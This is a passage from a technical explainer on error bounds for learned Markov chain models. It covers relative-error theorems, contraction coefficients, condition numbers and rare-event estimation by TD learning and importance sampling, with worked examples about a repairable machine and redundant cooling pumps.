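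| 100 | 0.51 | 0.881 | Above 1 | 0.982 | Above 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.881 | Above 1 | 0.982 | Above 1 |

The relative bounds are tighter here but still loose. The exponent in the bound on the odds is about twice as large as necessary. Each drawing that leads to the goal can be paired with one that leads to failure and differs from it in only N/2 arrows, while the bound allows all N − 1 to differ.

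Relative bounds also work for rare failures. When p rises from 0.60 to 0.61 with N = 100, the failure probability changes by a factor of 8, while the relative bound on this change is a factor of 150. This bound is loose, but it still puts the failure probability below one in a million, whereas the bound from row error and expected steps is vacuous.

Chatterjee proves a bound of this kind for two-player games, which include MDPs, and for a class of properties that includes everything LTL can express. For absolute errors, the bound first divides the largest error by the smallest positive transition probability. For the walk with a small d, Chatterjee's bound is about eight times the actual change. Chatterjee uses the same walk to show that any such bound must grow in proportion to the number of states.

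That growth is a serious limitation for large models. With 1,000 undecided states, guaranteeing the odds to within 10% requires every transition probability to be accurate to within about 0.005%. The relative standard error of a rare transition's estimated probability is about one over the square root of the number of times it occurs, so the data would have to contain every rare transition more than 400 million times.

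### O'Cinneide's theorem for long-run behaviour

The relative-error theory began with the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time a chain spends in each state, rather than with reachability probabilities. The chain must be irreducible, meaning it can get from any state to any other. In *Entrywise perturbation theory and error analysis for Markov chains*, O'Cinneide (1993) wanted to compute very small stationary probabilities reliably, such as the chance that a network buffer is full when the design allows one lost packet in a billion.

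The theorem covers a chain with n states in which every probability of moving to a different state has a relative error of at most e. Each stationary probability then has a relative error of at most

((1 + e)/(1 − e))ⁿ − 1

which is about 2ne for small e. It needs no condition number, so it holds equally for chains that mix quickly and chains that get stuck for ages.

O'Cinneide proves this one row at a time. Suppose only the row of state 1 is wrong, and divide the run into cycles that each begin with a visit to state 1. The faulty row determines which state comes next, and the rest of the cycle follows the correct probabilities. The expected number of visits to any state per cycle is a sum of positive terms, and the error multiplies each term by a factor between 1 − e and 1 + e. The sum therefore changes by a factor in that range, and so does the expected length of a cycle. A stationary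 probability is the ratio of the expected visits to the expected length, so it changes by at most a factor of (1 + e)/(1 − e). Correcting all n rows in turn gives a total change of at most a factor of ((1 + e)/(1 − e))^n.

The bound is nearly the best possible, as O'Cinneide's example shows. It is a line of n states where steps back towards the first state are much more likely than steps away from it. If the probability of every step away is too high by a fraction e and that of every step back is too low by the same fraction, the last state's stationary probability is too high by a fraction of about 2(n − 1)e.

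A formula in *Topological building blocks of nonequilibrium response* (Fancher and Horowitz, 2026) explains this number. It uses spanning trees, in which arrows lead from all the other states to one state, the root. Fancher and Horowitz choose one tree for each possible root. For each such set of trees, they add up the relative changes along the arrows of the tree rooted at a given state, then subtract the average of these sums over all roots. The relative change in that state's stationary probability is a weighted average of these differences. Every tree has n − 1 arrows, so the sum and the average are each at most (n − 1)e in size, and their difference is at most 2(n − 1)e.

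The same theory covers hitting probabilities if the man is sent back to the middle whenever he reaches either end of the street. Nam and Gunawardena trace this trick to the biophysicist Terrell Hill, who sketched it without a proof. The odds of success then equal the man's long-run visits to the goal divided by his visits to failure. O'Cinneide's theorem also bounds ratios of stationary probabilities such as this one. Only the N − 1 rows between the ends can be wrong, and each contributes a factor of at most r², so the bound on the odds is r^(2(N−1)), the same as from the tree formula.

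O'Cinneide's result also matters for the model checker's own arithmetic, because rounding introduces a small relative error in each number. Ordinary Gaussian elimination uses subtraction, which can make small probabilities inaccurate. O'Cinneide shows that a variant without subtraction computes every stationary probability of a 1,000-state chain, however small, to about four correct digits in double precision.

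### Errors in rarely visited states

O'Cinneide's theorem requires every transition probability to be accurate, including those in states the chain hardly ever visits, where a learner has the least data. *Perturbed Markov Chains* (Solan and Vieille, 2018) relaxes this condition, requiring a small relative error only on transitions that happen often.

Their measure of "often" uses ζ, a variant of conductance. For each set of states, the chain leaves the set on some share of all steps, and ζ is the smallest such share over all sets. A low ζ means that some part of the chain is nearly cut off from the rest. A transition is frequent if its share of all steps is at least a small fixed fraction of ζ. A learned model is close to the true one if every frequent transition has a relative error of at most β. The test also applies to the learned transition probabilities, so a close model can't contain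 a frequent transition that doesn't exist in the true one.

Suppose a chain moves from state 1 to state 3 with probability 0.001 and otherwise to state 2. From either state, it always returns to state 1. Suppose also that 1% of the moves out of state 3 really go to state 2. O'Cinneide's theorem doesn't apply, because the support has changed. An older bound, based on the average time to reach a state, allows a relative error of 1,000% in state 3's stationary probability. The true relative error is five in a million, since the chain is in state 3 on one step in 2,000.

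Solan and Vieille prove that the learned model's stationary probabilities have a relative error of at most 18βL if β and the threshold for a frequent transition are small enough. They also prove that the probability of leaving any set of states through a particular state, which is a reachability probability, changes by less than 12βL.

The theorem is hard to apply because L, an upper limit on the number of drawings in the tree formula, grows quickly, from 27 for three states to 132 billion for ten. To guarantee ten stationary probabilities within 10%, the probabilities of frequent transitions would have to be accurate to about four parts in 100 trillion. Even in the three-state example, the theorem doesn't cover an error as large as 1%, and it improves on the older bound only if state 1 moves to state 3 less than about once in a million visits. The result is more useful for explaining which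 errors matter than for calculating error bounds in engineering.

The closeness relation doesn't help with the random walk either. If the man returns to the middle after every run, he makes each possible step between neighbouring corners at least as often as he reaches failure, so every transition counts as frequent.

### A separate sensitivity for every transition

Most earlier bounds multiply the size of the error by a single condition number for the whole chain, often one based on mixing. Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp Entrywise Perturbation Bounds for Markov Chains*, instead calculate a sensitivity for every pair of states i and j. Suppose the chance of moving from i to j rises by a small amount, and the chance of staying in i falls by the same amount. The largest relative change in any stationary probability, divided by the size of the error, is at most

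1/P_i[reach j before returning to i]

and at least half of this. P_i means the probability for a chain started in i.

Making a direct move from i to j slightly more likely matters little if the chain easily gets from i to j anyway, but it matters more if the chain almost always returns to i first. The probability in the denominator is at least the probability of moving directly from i to j, so an existing transition with probability 0.1 has a sensitivity of at most 10. O'Cinneide's theorem follows from this simpler bound.

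Thiede and colleagues test their bound on a simplified model from physics, in which a particle moves around a ring of L positions with two hills and two valleys. The particle is more likely to step downhill than uphill. As L grows, the hills become harder to cross, and moves between the valleys become exponentially rare.

All eight condition numbers in a published survey grow exponentially with L in this example, but the sensitivity to an error in a step between neighbouring positions never exceeds 7.4, however large L is. Errors in moves from a hilltop to other positions also have little effect, because the particle soon rolls down. The very high sensitivities are to errors in moves such as a direct jump from one valley to the other. A single condition number must account for that jump too, even if the engineer knows that the particle can only move one position at a time.

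Sensitivity also varies widely between transitions in the random walk. In the fair model with returns to the middle, the sensitivity to a step between neighbouring corners is at most 2. A direct jump from the middle to the goal has a sensitivity of N, because the man reaches the goal from the middle before coming back with probability only 1/N. Suppose N = 1,000 and the model omits such a jump, which has probability 0.0001. The sensitivity implies that the odds of success change by up to about 10%. The true odds are 10% higher than the model's, so his chance of reaching the goal is 52.4% instead of 50%. The tree-formula bound doesn't apply here, because the model gives the jump probability zero.

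A sensitivity describes only small errors around one chain, so Thiede and colleagues also prove a bound for errors of any size. The engineer subtracts the error margin from each learned probability and replaces negative results with zero. Each row of the resulting table adds up to less than 1, and the missing probability is treated as the chance that the run ends at that step. For each pair of states i and j, the engineer computes the chance that a run starting at i reaches j before it returns to i or ends. Dividing the error in each entry by the chance for that pair and adding the results gives an upper limit on the change in the logarithm of every stationary probability. Computing all these chances takes about as much work as inverting one matrix.

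Wider margins weaken the bound, especially for distant pairs of states, because a run is more likely to end before it gets from one to the other. With margins of 2% in the ring example, the limit for neighbouring positions rises only from 7.4 to 7.6. But if a margin is as large as the estimate, the transition disappears from the table. If the remaining transitions no longer connect all the states, the method gives no bound, since the true chain might have a part that it can never leave.

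## A machine that fails and is repaired: mixing and contraction as limits on error

The leaking controller's error grew with the horizon because the controller never recovered from a failure. Suppose instead that at each step a working machine breaks down with probability a, and a broken one is repaired with probability b. In the long run, breakdowns and repairs balance, so the machine is down a fraction a/(a + b) of the time.

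With a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the machine is down 9.1% of the time. An engineer's model with a = 0.011 gives 9.9%. The error in the probability of being down at any given step never exceeds one percentage point, even after a million steps.

To see why, let d_t be the probability that the machine is down after t steps. It is down one step later if it was working and broke, or if it was down and the mechanic didn't fix it:

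d_(t+1) = a(1 − d_t) + (1 − b)d_t

Suppose the model has a + δ in place of a, and put hats on its values. Subtracting the true equation from the model's gives

d̂_(t+1) − d_(t+1) = δ(1 − d̂_t) + (1 − a − b)(d̂_t − d_t)

Each step adds at most δ of new error and keeps 89% of the old error. The total error is therefore at most δ(1 + 0.89 + 0.89² + …), which is δ/(a + b), or 0.0091. The actual error is 0.0082.

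The factor 1/(a + b), here 9.1 steps, is roughly the time over which the effect of the machine's starting state fades. If one machine starts in working order and another starts broken, their probabilities of being down differ by 1 at first, and this difference also shrinks to 89% of its size at each step. About a third of it is left after nine steps and less than 1% after 40. This fading is called mixing.

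### The contraction coefficient

For a chain with more than two states, the contraction coefficient τ replaces 1 − a − b. τ, often called the ergodicity coefficient or Dobrushin coefficient, is the largest total variation distance between any two rows of the transition matrix. The machine's rows are (0.99, 0.01) when it is working and (0.10, 0.90) when it is broken, so τ is 0.89.

One step of a chain multiplies the distance between any two starting distributions by at most τ. If e_t is the total variation distance between the true and learned distributions after t steps, then

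e_(t+1) ≤ ε/2 + τe_t

and if both start in the same state, e_t is at most (ε/2)(1 − τ^t)/(1 − τ). Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz (2024), in *Perturbations of Markov Chains*, prove a slightly simpler bound, which is ε/2 times the smaller of t and 1/(1 − τ). It starts out as the linear bound from the leaking controller and then levels off. The leaking controller has a τ of 0.9995, so its bound levels off only after 2,000 steps, when it has already reached 1.

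The theorem still holds with the two chains swapped, so an engineer with a reliable limit on the row error can compute τ from the learned model without knowing the real machine's τ. Here the learned τ is 0.889, which gives a bound of 0.0090.

Sometimes τ is 1 even though the chain forgets its starting state quickly. Suppose a broken machine waits for a mechanic, who arrives with probability 0.1 per step, and the repair then takes one step. A waiting machine and one under repair have no possible next state in common, so τ is 1. But after two steps, the largest distance between the distributions reached from any two starting states is 0.89. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (2016) points out that a coefficient below 1 over several steps is enough for the chain to converge. If the N-step coefficient is τ_N, the long-run error is at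 most N(ε/2)/(1 − τ_N), which is about 18 times ε/2 in this example. *Perturbation theory and uniform ergodicity for discrete-time Markov chains* (Mao and Song, 2020) proves a bound of this kind that also covers infinite state spaces, with a constant twice as large.

Some chains have a known rate of convergence instead. A chain is uniformly ergodic if there are constants C and ρ < 1 such that, from every starting state, its distance from the long-run distribution after t steps is at most Cρ^t. *Sensitivity and Convergence of Uniformly Ergodic Markov Chains* (Mitrophanov, 2005) derives error bounds from this rate.

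The constant C can make a simple version of such a bound very loose. Suppose the N-step contraction coefficient is at most 100 × 0.9^N. Summing this expression over all N gives 1,000, so the bound is 1,000 times ε/2. But no contraction coefficient exceeds 1, and 100 × 0.9^N stays above 1 until N = 44. Using 1 for the earlier terms reduces the multiplier to about 54. Rudolf and Schweizer (2015), in *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance*, note that this improvement works for total variation but not for distances in general.

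### Long-run shares and condition numbers

There is also an exact formula for the error in the long-run shares. Let the row vector π list the share of time the chain spends in each state, and let Π be the matrix with π in every row. Paul Schweitzer's 1968 analysis used the fundamental matrix Z = (I − P + Π)⁻¹, where P is the transition matrix. The formula is

π̂ − π = π̂(P̂ − P)Z

Breen and Kirkland's *A Structured Condition Number for Kemeny's Constant* gives a short derivation with a closely related matrix. The learned shares satisfy π̂ = π̂P̂, so π̂(P̂ − P) = π̂(I − P). Multiplying on the right by Z gives π̂ − π, because (I − P)Z = I − Π and π̂Π = π.

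This is the exact error identity's counterpart for a run that never ends. Such a run visits every state infinitely often, so total visits are no longer useful. Instead, the difference between two rows of Z gives the extra visits from starting in one state rather than the other. On average, a machine that starts broken spends 9.1 more steps down than one that starts working. The learned machine works 90.1% of the time, and each working step wrongly moves probability 0.001 to "down". Multiplying 0.901 by 0.001 and 9.1 gives the whole error of 0.0082.

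Researchers have turned this formula into many condition numbers, of which Breen and Kirkland single out two. Moshe Haviv and Ludo Van der Heyden's number limits the error in any one state's share, and Eugene Seneta's limits the sum of the errors over all states. No smaller number gives a valid limit of either kind for every possible error in the transition matrix. Seneta's number is a contraction coefficient computed from a generalized inverse of I − P instead of from P. In an earlier letter, *Perturbation of the Stationary Distribution Measured by Ergodicity Coefficients* (1988), Seneta assessed sensitivity using an easily calculated coefficient of P.

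For a two-state chain, *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) calculates these numbers as 1/(2(a + b)) and 1/(a + b). If a is off by δ, the row error is 2δ, so the limit for one state is again δ/(a + b).

Kemeny's constant also works as a condition number, though not always the smallest one. It is the average number of steps to reach a destination state picked at random according to the long-run shares, and it is the same from every starting state. For the machine it is 9.1 steps. If the machine starts out working, the destination is "down" 9.1% of the time and takes 100 steps on average to reach, and otherwise the machine is already at its destination. A chain that quickly reaches the states where it spends most of its time is therefore insensitive to errors.

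*Uniform Stability of Markov Chains* (Ipsen and Meyer, 1994) proves that if small changes in the transition probabilities cause only a small relative change in one state's long-run share of time, they cause only small absolute changes in every state's share.

### Large systems

A system's layout determines whether these bounds get worse as the system grows. Abbas and colleagues compare a ring, where the chain moves only between neighbours, with a star, where every move between outer states passes through a hub.

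In a ring of n states with probability 0.25 of moving to each neighbour, the smallest condition number for a single state's share is n/4 when n is even. With 1,000 states and a row error of 0.001, the bound allows an error of 25 percentage points in a share of 0.1%. If a machine has 1,000 kinds of fault and the mechanic fixes each with probability 0.1 per step, its states form a star with "working" as the hub. The star's condition number is 5, and adding more kinds of fault doesn't change it. Any two states in the star are at most two moves apart, while the distance across the ring grows with its size.

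A condition number also allows for the worst pattern of errors. If the model's a and b are both 10% too high, its estimate of the share of time spent down is exactly right, but the bound still allows an error of 9.1 percentage points. Abbas and colleagues obtain closer bounds by substituting the exact formula into itself several times. Their method requires knowing the change in the transition matrix, so it suits a planned change better than an unknown estimation error.

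They apply related methods to a queue whose server sometimes breaks down at the start of a service. On average, half a customer arrives during each service and during each repair. For an unlimited queue, their numerical error bounds are poor, but their method guarantees stability for any breakdown probability below 1/2. This limit is exact because each completed service removes one customer, so if more than half of the attempts end in a breakdown, customers arrive faster than they leave.

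### Time spent down and the chance of ever breaking down

The machine is down only 9.1% of the time, but it is almost certain to break down eventually. Starting from working order, the probabilities are:

| Steps | Down at that step, true | Down at that step, model | At least one breakdown, true | At least one breakdown, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 6.9% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 9.9% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
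| 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.9% | 99.996% | 99.998% |

If a breakdown means a late delivery, the engineer probably cares about the share of time spent down. If it means an explosion, only the first breakdown matters, and mixing puts no useful limit on the error in its probability. Suppose the true a is 0.00001 and the model has 0.00002. The machine's past still has little effect on its state after about ten steps, and the share of time down changes only from 0.01% to 0.02%. But the chance of a breakdown within 100,000 steps rises from 63% to 86%. A model that leaves out breakdowns gets the share of time down almost exactly right, but gives 0 instead of 1 for the chance of ever breaking down.

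A chain's mixing time is related to how soon it reaches states where it spends a lot of time. For reversible chains, which make each move as often as its reverse in the long run, the mixing time matches the longest average time to reach any large set of states, up to a constant factor. A set is large if its long-run share of the chain's time is at least some fixed fraction below one half. The mixing time in this theorem is that of a slowed-down version of the chain that stays put half the time. *Mixing Times and Hitting Times for General Markov Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and Smith, 2018) extends the theorem from finite chains to many continuous ones. In our example, the machine takes ten steps on average to get from "down" to "working", its common state. No such theorem covers rare states, and failure is usually meant to be rare.

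For the chance of ever failing, the useful condition is fast absorption, which means that each run soon reaches an outcome. Suppose a mission ends safely with probability c at each step, unless the machine breaks first. This is the waiting state with two exits again. The chance of a breakdown during the mission is a/(a + c), and an error of δ in a changes it by at most δ/(a + c). With c = 0.1, the true and modelled chances are 9.1% and 9.9%, the same figures as for the repairable machine. (The measure of absorption in the AI agent case is the chain's conditioning.)

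Resetting the machine between missions keeps the error in each mission's failure probability small, but it doesn't limit the error in the probability that at least one mission fails. That probability reaches 99% after 50 missions.

Fast absorption and fast mixing are different properties. The repairable machine mixes quickly and is never absorbed. The drone's flights end quickly, but crashed and landed are separate absorbing states, so the drone's contraction coefficient is 1 over any number of steps.

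### Learned simulators of continuous systems

Contraction also applies to systems with continuous states, such as temperatures or positions. Suppose a learned simulator predicts a tank's temperature one minute ahead with an error of at most η. The system has Lipschitz constant L if one step multiplies the gap between any two temperatures by at most L. If the simulation starts at the right temperature, its error follows the same recursion as before, with L in place of τ:

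e_(t+1) ≤ η + Le_t

For L below 1, the error never exceeds η/(1 − L). For L above 1, the bound is η(L^t − 1)/(L − 1), which grows exponentially. With η = 0.01 degrees, the limits are:

| Lipschitz constant | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 degrees | 0.1 degrees |
| 1.0 | 0.1 degrees | 1 degree |
| 1.1 | 0.16 degrees | 1,378 degrees |

A system that multiplies every gap by 1.1 attains the exponential bound when its simulator always errs by 0.01 degrees in the same direction. A real tank would boil before the error could grow indefinitely, but by then the simulation would already be useless for predicting its temperature. The recursion also works with the simulator's Lipschitz constant in place of the system's, so an engineer can use whichever is easier to bound.

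If the system is random, the Wasserstein distance replaces the gap between two temperatures. It is the smallest average gap between outcomes that can be achieved by pairing the outcomes of one distribution with those of the other. Total variation is the special case in which any two different states are a distance of 1 apart, and it is often too strict for continuous systems. If nothing is random and a simulator's prediction is always 0.01 degrees too high, the total variation distance from the truth is 1, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.01.

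A Markov chain can increase the distance between two distributions in one step and still reduce it over several. *Pathwise stability of Wasserstein contractive Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2026) therefore calls a chain contractive if its contraction coefficient is below 1 over some number of steps and finite over one step.

The problem is harder when the one-step error has no upper limit. Suppose 90% of the tank's deviation from its target temperature remains after each minute, but the simulator uses 91%. The one-step error is then 1% of the current deviation, and that deviation can be arbitrarily large if the random disturbances are unlimited. Rudolf and colleagues therefore divide the error by a function that grows with the deviation. They also require the simulated system to return towards normal on average, so that large deviations are rare.

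A small error in temperature can cause a large error in the chance of crossing a safety limit if many runs come very close to the limit. Contraction still helps if the true and simulated temperatures receive the same random disturbances. With L = 0.9 and η = 0.01, each simulated run then always stays within 0.1 degrees of the corresponding true run. The true chance of exceeding 80 degrees within H steps therefore lies between the simulator's chances of exceeding 80.1 and 79.9 degrees, for any H. The engineer can compute both and see whether the difference matters.

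### Checking mixing from data

An engineer with a reliable row error for every state can easily check contraction. The contraction coefficients of two chains differ by at most their row error ε, since each of the two rows being compared can be off by ε/2. The learned machine has τ = 0.889 and ε = 0.002, so the true τ is at most 0.891. *Differentially Private Data-Driven Markov Chain Modeling* (2026) uses an inequality of this kind to show that adding noise to a model for privacy has a limited effect on its mixing. *Markov matrix perturbations to optimize dynamical and entropy functionals* (2025) proves that a contracting chain still contracts after a small enough change.

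Often the engineer has only one long run, in which successive observations depend on each other. How much the engineer can learn from it depends on the mixing speed, which is also unknown. Karagulyan and Alquier face this problem in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2026), where they predict how well a trained program will perform on new data from a Markov chain. Their error bound contains the pseudo-spectral gap, a measure of mixing speed based on the eigenvalues of the chain run forwards and backwards. A larger gap means faster mixing, and the machine's gap is 0.21.

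Earlier authors assumed a lower limit on quantities such as the gap. Karagulyan and Alquier object that with an assumed limit of 0.1, the bound is invalid if the true gap is 0.05 and far too loose if it is 0.9. They estimate the gap from the run, using a method by Geoffrey Wolfer and Aryeh Kontorovich. In simulations, the resulting bound was almost as tight as the one computed from the true gap.

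The guarantee for the estimate requires a lot of data, especially if some state is rare. For the machine, it takes about 4.5 million steps to estimate the gap to within 10% with 95% confidence, even if an unspecified constant in the formula is only 1. Counting repairs takes far less data. A run of 11,000 steps contains about 100 repairs, enough to estimate b, and therefore roughly a + b, with a standard error of about 10%. The general guarantee requires more data because it covers chains whose structure is unknown. It fails for infinite state spaces, where the rarest state's share is zero, unless the engineer makes strong assumptions about the chain.

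The guarantee also requires the run to be much longer than the unknown mixing time. Suppose the machine switches between its normal mode and a worn mode with probability one in a million per step in either direction. When worn, it breaks down with probability 0.1 per step instead of 0.01. In the long run it is down about 30% of the time. But a run of 10,000 steps that starts in the normal mode has a 99% chance of never entering the worn mode, and all the data then suggest that the machine mixes in nine steps and is down 9% of the time.

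Several runs from different starting conditions expose slow modes like this better, if some start with a worn machine. Leskelä and Dreveton (2026) analyse such data in *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths*. In their bound for the long-run shares, the pseudo-spectral gap reduces the effective length of each run, so 1,000 steps of the machine count as about 207. Their bound for the transition probabilities has no such reduction once there is enough data overall. Slow mixing therefore harms estimates of the long-run shares taken directly from the data more than it harms estimates of the transition probabilities.

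Their analysis also allows each run to come from a slightly different machine. In one simulation, they split 10,000 observations of a ten-state ring among varying numbers of runs. When all the runs followed the same chain, the number of runs hardly affected the error in the estimated transition matrix. But when each run's transition probabilities were randomly changed by a small amount, the error fell as the number of runs rose to about 100, because the differences between the chains averaged out.

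## Redundant components that must all fail: relative error in very small failure probabilities

Suppose a plant has three cooling pumps. Each time it needs cooling, it starts pump 1. If pump 1 fails to start, the plant tries pump 2, and if that fails too, it tries pump 3. Each pump fails with probability 0.001, independently of the others, so on average the plant loses cooling in one out of a billion attempts.

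Absolute error is a poor measure of accuracy for probabilities this small. A model in which the plant never loses cooling underestimates the probability of losing it by only 0.000000001, and a model in which each pump fails with probability 0.002 overestimates it by 0.000000007. Both would meet almost any absolute error limit. But over a billion attempts, the first model predicts no losses of cooling and the second predicts an average of eight, when the true average is one. Relative error shows how large these mistakes are, at 100% for the first model and 700% for the second.

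### Testing the pumps one at a time

The 1/√(np) rule for rare events gives a relative standard error of 20% at 25 failures. Observing that many failures takes about 25,000 starts for one pump and 25 billion attempts for the whole system.

The engineer can instead test each pump 25,000 times and multiply the three estimates. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the relative standard error of the product is √(1.04³ − 1), or about 35%. If all three estimates are 20% too high, the product is 73% too high, since 1.2³ = 1.73. The three estimates share the same error when the engineer tests only one pump and uses the result for all three.

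To reduce the product's relative error to 20%, the engineer needs about 76,000 starts per pump, or 230,000 in total. A fourth pump would raise the total to about 400,000. Observing the whole system instead would require 25 trillion attempts with four pumps, up from 25 billion with three.

### Why whole runs give no gain

Learning a Markov chain doesn't save this much data if the data consist of whole runs from the initial state.

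Suppose the engineer records 25 million attempts. Pump 1 fails in about 25,000 of them, and pump 2 fails in about 25 of those. Pump 3 is therefore tried only about 25 times, and it will almost certainly work every time. If it does, the learned chain will give both pump 3 and the whole system a failure probability of 0.

In general, if n attempts contain n₁ failures of pump 1, n₂ of which continue with a failure of pump 2 and n₃ with a failure of all three, the learned probability of losing cooling is

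(n₁/n) × (n₂/n₁) × (n₃/n₂) = n₃/n

This is the plain Monte Carlo estimate, the share of attempts in which the plant lost cooling. The engineer could have found it by ignoring the pumps and counting the system failures.

The same equality holds for any finite chain, including one with loops, if each run begins in the start state and ends when it reaches failure or returns to the start. Let N_i be the total number of visits to state i over n runs, and N_ij the number of moves from i to j. The learned transition probability is N_ij/N_i. In the learned chain, the expected number of visits per run to an intermediate state j must equal the expected number of moves into j. The observed averages N_i/n satisfy this condition, because

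Σ (N_i/n)(N_ij/N_i) = Σ N_ij/n = N_j/n

where the sums run over i. The condition has only one solution, since every recorded run ended, so the learned chain's expected visits are exactly the observed averages. Its failure probability is the expected number of moves into failure, which by the same cancellation is the number of failed runs divided by n.

Singh and Sutton proved a general version of this result in 1996, according to *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator and its Relation to LSTD* (Grünewälder and Obermayer, 2009). The two estimates coincide for a state if every recorded run passes through that state before reaching any of its possible successors. Grünewälder and Obermayer add that no other unbiased estimator based on the same runs has a smaller variance. They also show that the equality fails for discounted rewards, because it then matters when a reward arrives.

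A gain therefore requires data from runs that start from other states, or knowledge that the runs don't contain. If the engineer knows that the three pumps are identical, even 25,000 whole attempts are informative, because the 25 failures of pump 1 can also be used to estimate the failure probabilities of pumps 2 and 3.

### Starting from every state

*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) shows how large the gain from other starting points can be. The chain in its example moves one position at a time along a line with three valleys, one at each end and one in the middle, and rarely climbs out of a valley. Cheng and Weare estimate the probability that a run starting next to the left end reaches the right end before the left end. With 80 positions, this probability is about 3 in 10 million.

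Plain simulation would need about 90 million complete runs to estimate this probability with a relative error of 20%. By Cheng and Weare's variance formula, a chain learned from about half a million single steps gives the same accuracy if equally many steps start from each position. They also prove that the data needed for a given relative accuracy grow no faster than the cube of the number of states, even when plain simulation needs exponentially more. The proof assumes that reasonably likely moves connect all the states and that long jumps are very unlikely.

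When Cheng and Weare instead drew the starting points from the chain's long-run distribution, the relative error again grew exponentially with the number of positions. With 80 positions and 5 million steps, they usually couldn't compute an estimate, because the chain spends so little time on the hills that the data can easily miss a position there.

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) likewise finds that the gain from a learned chain can be "enormous or nonexistent", depending on how much the chain can pool data from different runs. For the pumps, the equivalent of starting from every state is to disable pump 1 on purpose and test what happens next.

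### Importance sampling

If the transition probabilities are known but the chain is too large to solve, an engineer can estimate the probability of a rare event by importance sampling. The engineer simulates a chain in which failures are more likely, then corrects for the change by giving each run a weight equal to its probability in the original chain divided by its probability in the altered one.

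Suppose each pump fails with probability 0.5 in the simulation. All three then fail with probability 1/8, compared with one in a billion in the original chain, so each attempt in which all three fail gets a weight of 8 in a billion. The engineer adds up these weights and divides by the total number of attempts, which gives the right answer on average. A relative standard error of 20% takes 175 simulated attempts instead of 25 billion.

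The relative error of a single simulated attempt is its standard deviation divided by the true probability. Here it is √7, however reliable the real pumps are. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, call this property bounded relative error, which means that the relative error stays below a fixed limit as the failure probability goes to zero. Plain simulation lacks this property because its relative error per attempt is about 32,000 for a probability of one in a billion and keeps growing without limit as the probability falls.

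The best altered chain moves from state x to state z with a probability proportional to p_xz v(z), where p_xz is the original transition probability and v(z) is the probability of failure from z. Every run then fails and has the same weight, which equals the probability of failure from the starting state. But knowing v would make the simulation unnecessary, so practical methods approximate it. Reijsbergen and colleagues use the paths to failure that need the fewest rare moves. Their method works less well if a system is reliable because of many redundant components instead of a few very reliable ones. *Accelerated Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation via Neural Network-Driven Importance Sampling* (2026) uses a neural network to approximate v.

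*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adapts the altered probabilities during the simulation. In one test, a trained program crossing a small grid failed about four times in a thousand, for example by entering lava. The method's estimate settled after 552 runs, compared with 19,306 for plain simulation. Its runs were longer, so it needed about a ninth as many simulated steps.

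The result can be misleading if some runs are much rarer in the altered chain than in the original, because their weights are huge and the simulation may never produce them. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) warns that when the weights have no upper limit, the interval computed from them isn't a true confidence interval.

### A tight interval around the wrong number

Importance sampling needs the original transition probabilities to calculate the weights. If those probabilities are estimates, the simulation gives a precise failure probability for the learned model, which may be far from the true failure probability.

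In *Importance Sampling of Interval Markov Chains*, Jegourel, Wang and Sun (2019) show how a small row error can produce a large relative error in a failure probability. Their example is a chain that must make two moves to fail. The first move has probability 0.0001 and the second has probability 0.05. If the chain doesn't make the second move, it returns to the start. The true failure probability is 5.0 in a million. Their learned model puts the two probabilities at 0.0003 and 0.0498. The row error is only 0.0004, but the model's failure probability is 14.9 in a million.

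They then used the best possible altered chain for the learned model. Every run had the same weight, so the 95% confidence interval shrank to the single number 14.9 in a million. The interval never contained the true value in 100 repetitions. More simulation can't fix this, because the interval measures only the simulation's random variation.

### Putting the transition errors into the interval

Jegourel and colleagues address this by giving each transition probability an interval and looking for the lowest and highest failure probabilities that these intervals allow. They simulate only once and record how often each failed run used each transition. From these counts, they can recalculate all the weights for any other set of transition probabilities.

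To find the extremes, they draw random sets of transition probabilities from within the intervals, with each row adding up to 1. They keep the sets that give the lowest and highest estimates and stop when 1,000 draws in a row improve neither. The final interval runs from the lowest estimate to the highest, plus a margin for simulation error at each end.

They compared this method with ordinary importance sampling in 100 repetitions of 10,000 runs each, with a nominal confidence of 95%:

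| | Two-move example | Group repair model |
|---|---|---|
| True failure probability | 5.0 in a million | 1.179 in 10 million |
| Ordinary interval, average | 14.9 to 14.9 in a million | 1.104 to 1.171 in 10 million |
| Ordinary intervals containing the true value | 0% | 27% |
| New interval, average | 2.5 to 27 in a million | 1.029 to 1.216 in 10 million |
| New intervals containing the true value | 100% | 75% |

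The group repair model has 125 states and 12 components, all of which must fail before the system returns to full working order. One parameter sets all the failure rates. The estimate of this parameter was 0.5% too low, which made the computed failure probability 5% too low.

The new method is a clear improvement, but 75% is well short of the promised 95%. The random search can miss the extremes of the range of failure probabilities that the parameter's interval allows, and on average the new intervals covered only 83% of that range. In a larger model with 40,820 states, the parameter could lie anywhere from 0.00082 to 0.00118, but the new intervals contained the true failure probability only when the parameter was between 0.00088 and 0.00112. Jegourel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully established the method's validity.

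They also tested the new method on a 70-state model learned from the logs of a small water treatment plant in Singapore. They estimated the probability that the water level would exceed a threshold within 30 steps of a certain failure. Ordinary importance sampling gave an average interval of 1.2% to 1.7%, but some of its intervals from separate repetitions didn't overlap. The new method gave 0.7% to 2.2%. The true probability is unknown, so this experiment can't show how often either method's intervals contain it.

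Using an interval for each transition can also make the range for the system too wide, because it ignores the cancellation of independent errors. If each of three pumps fails 25 times in 25,000 starts, the 95% interval for each pump's failure probability runs from 0.00065 to 0.00148. Multiplying the three lower ends and the three upper ends gives a range of 0.27 to 3.2 in a billion for the system's failure probability. Treating the errors as independent gives about 0.5 to 2.0 in a billion. The wider range is safer if the same faulty test procedure may have affected all three estimates.

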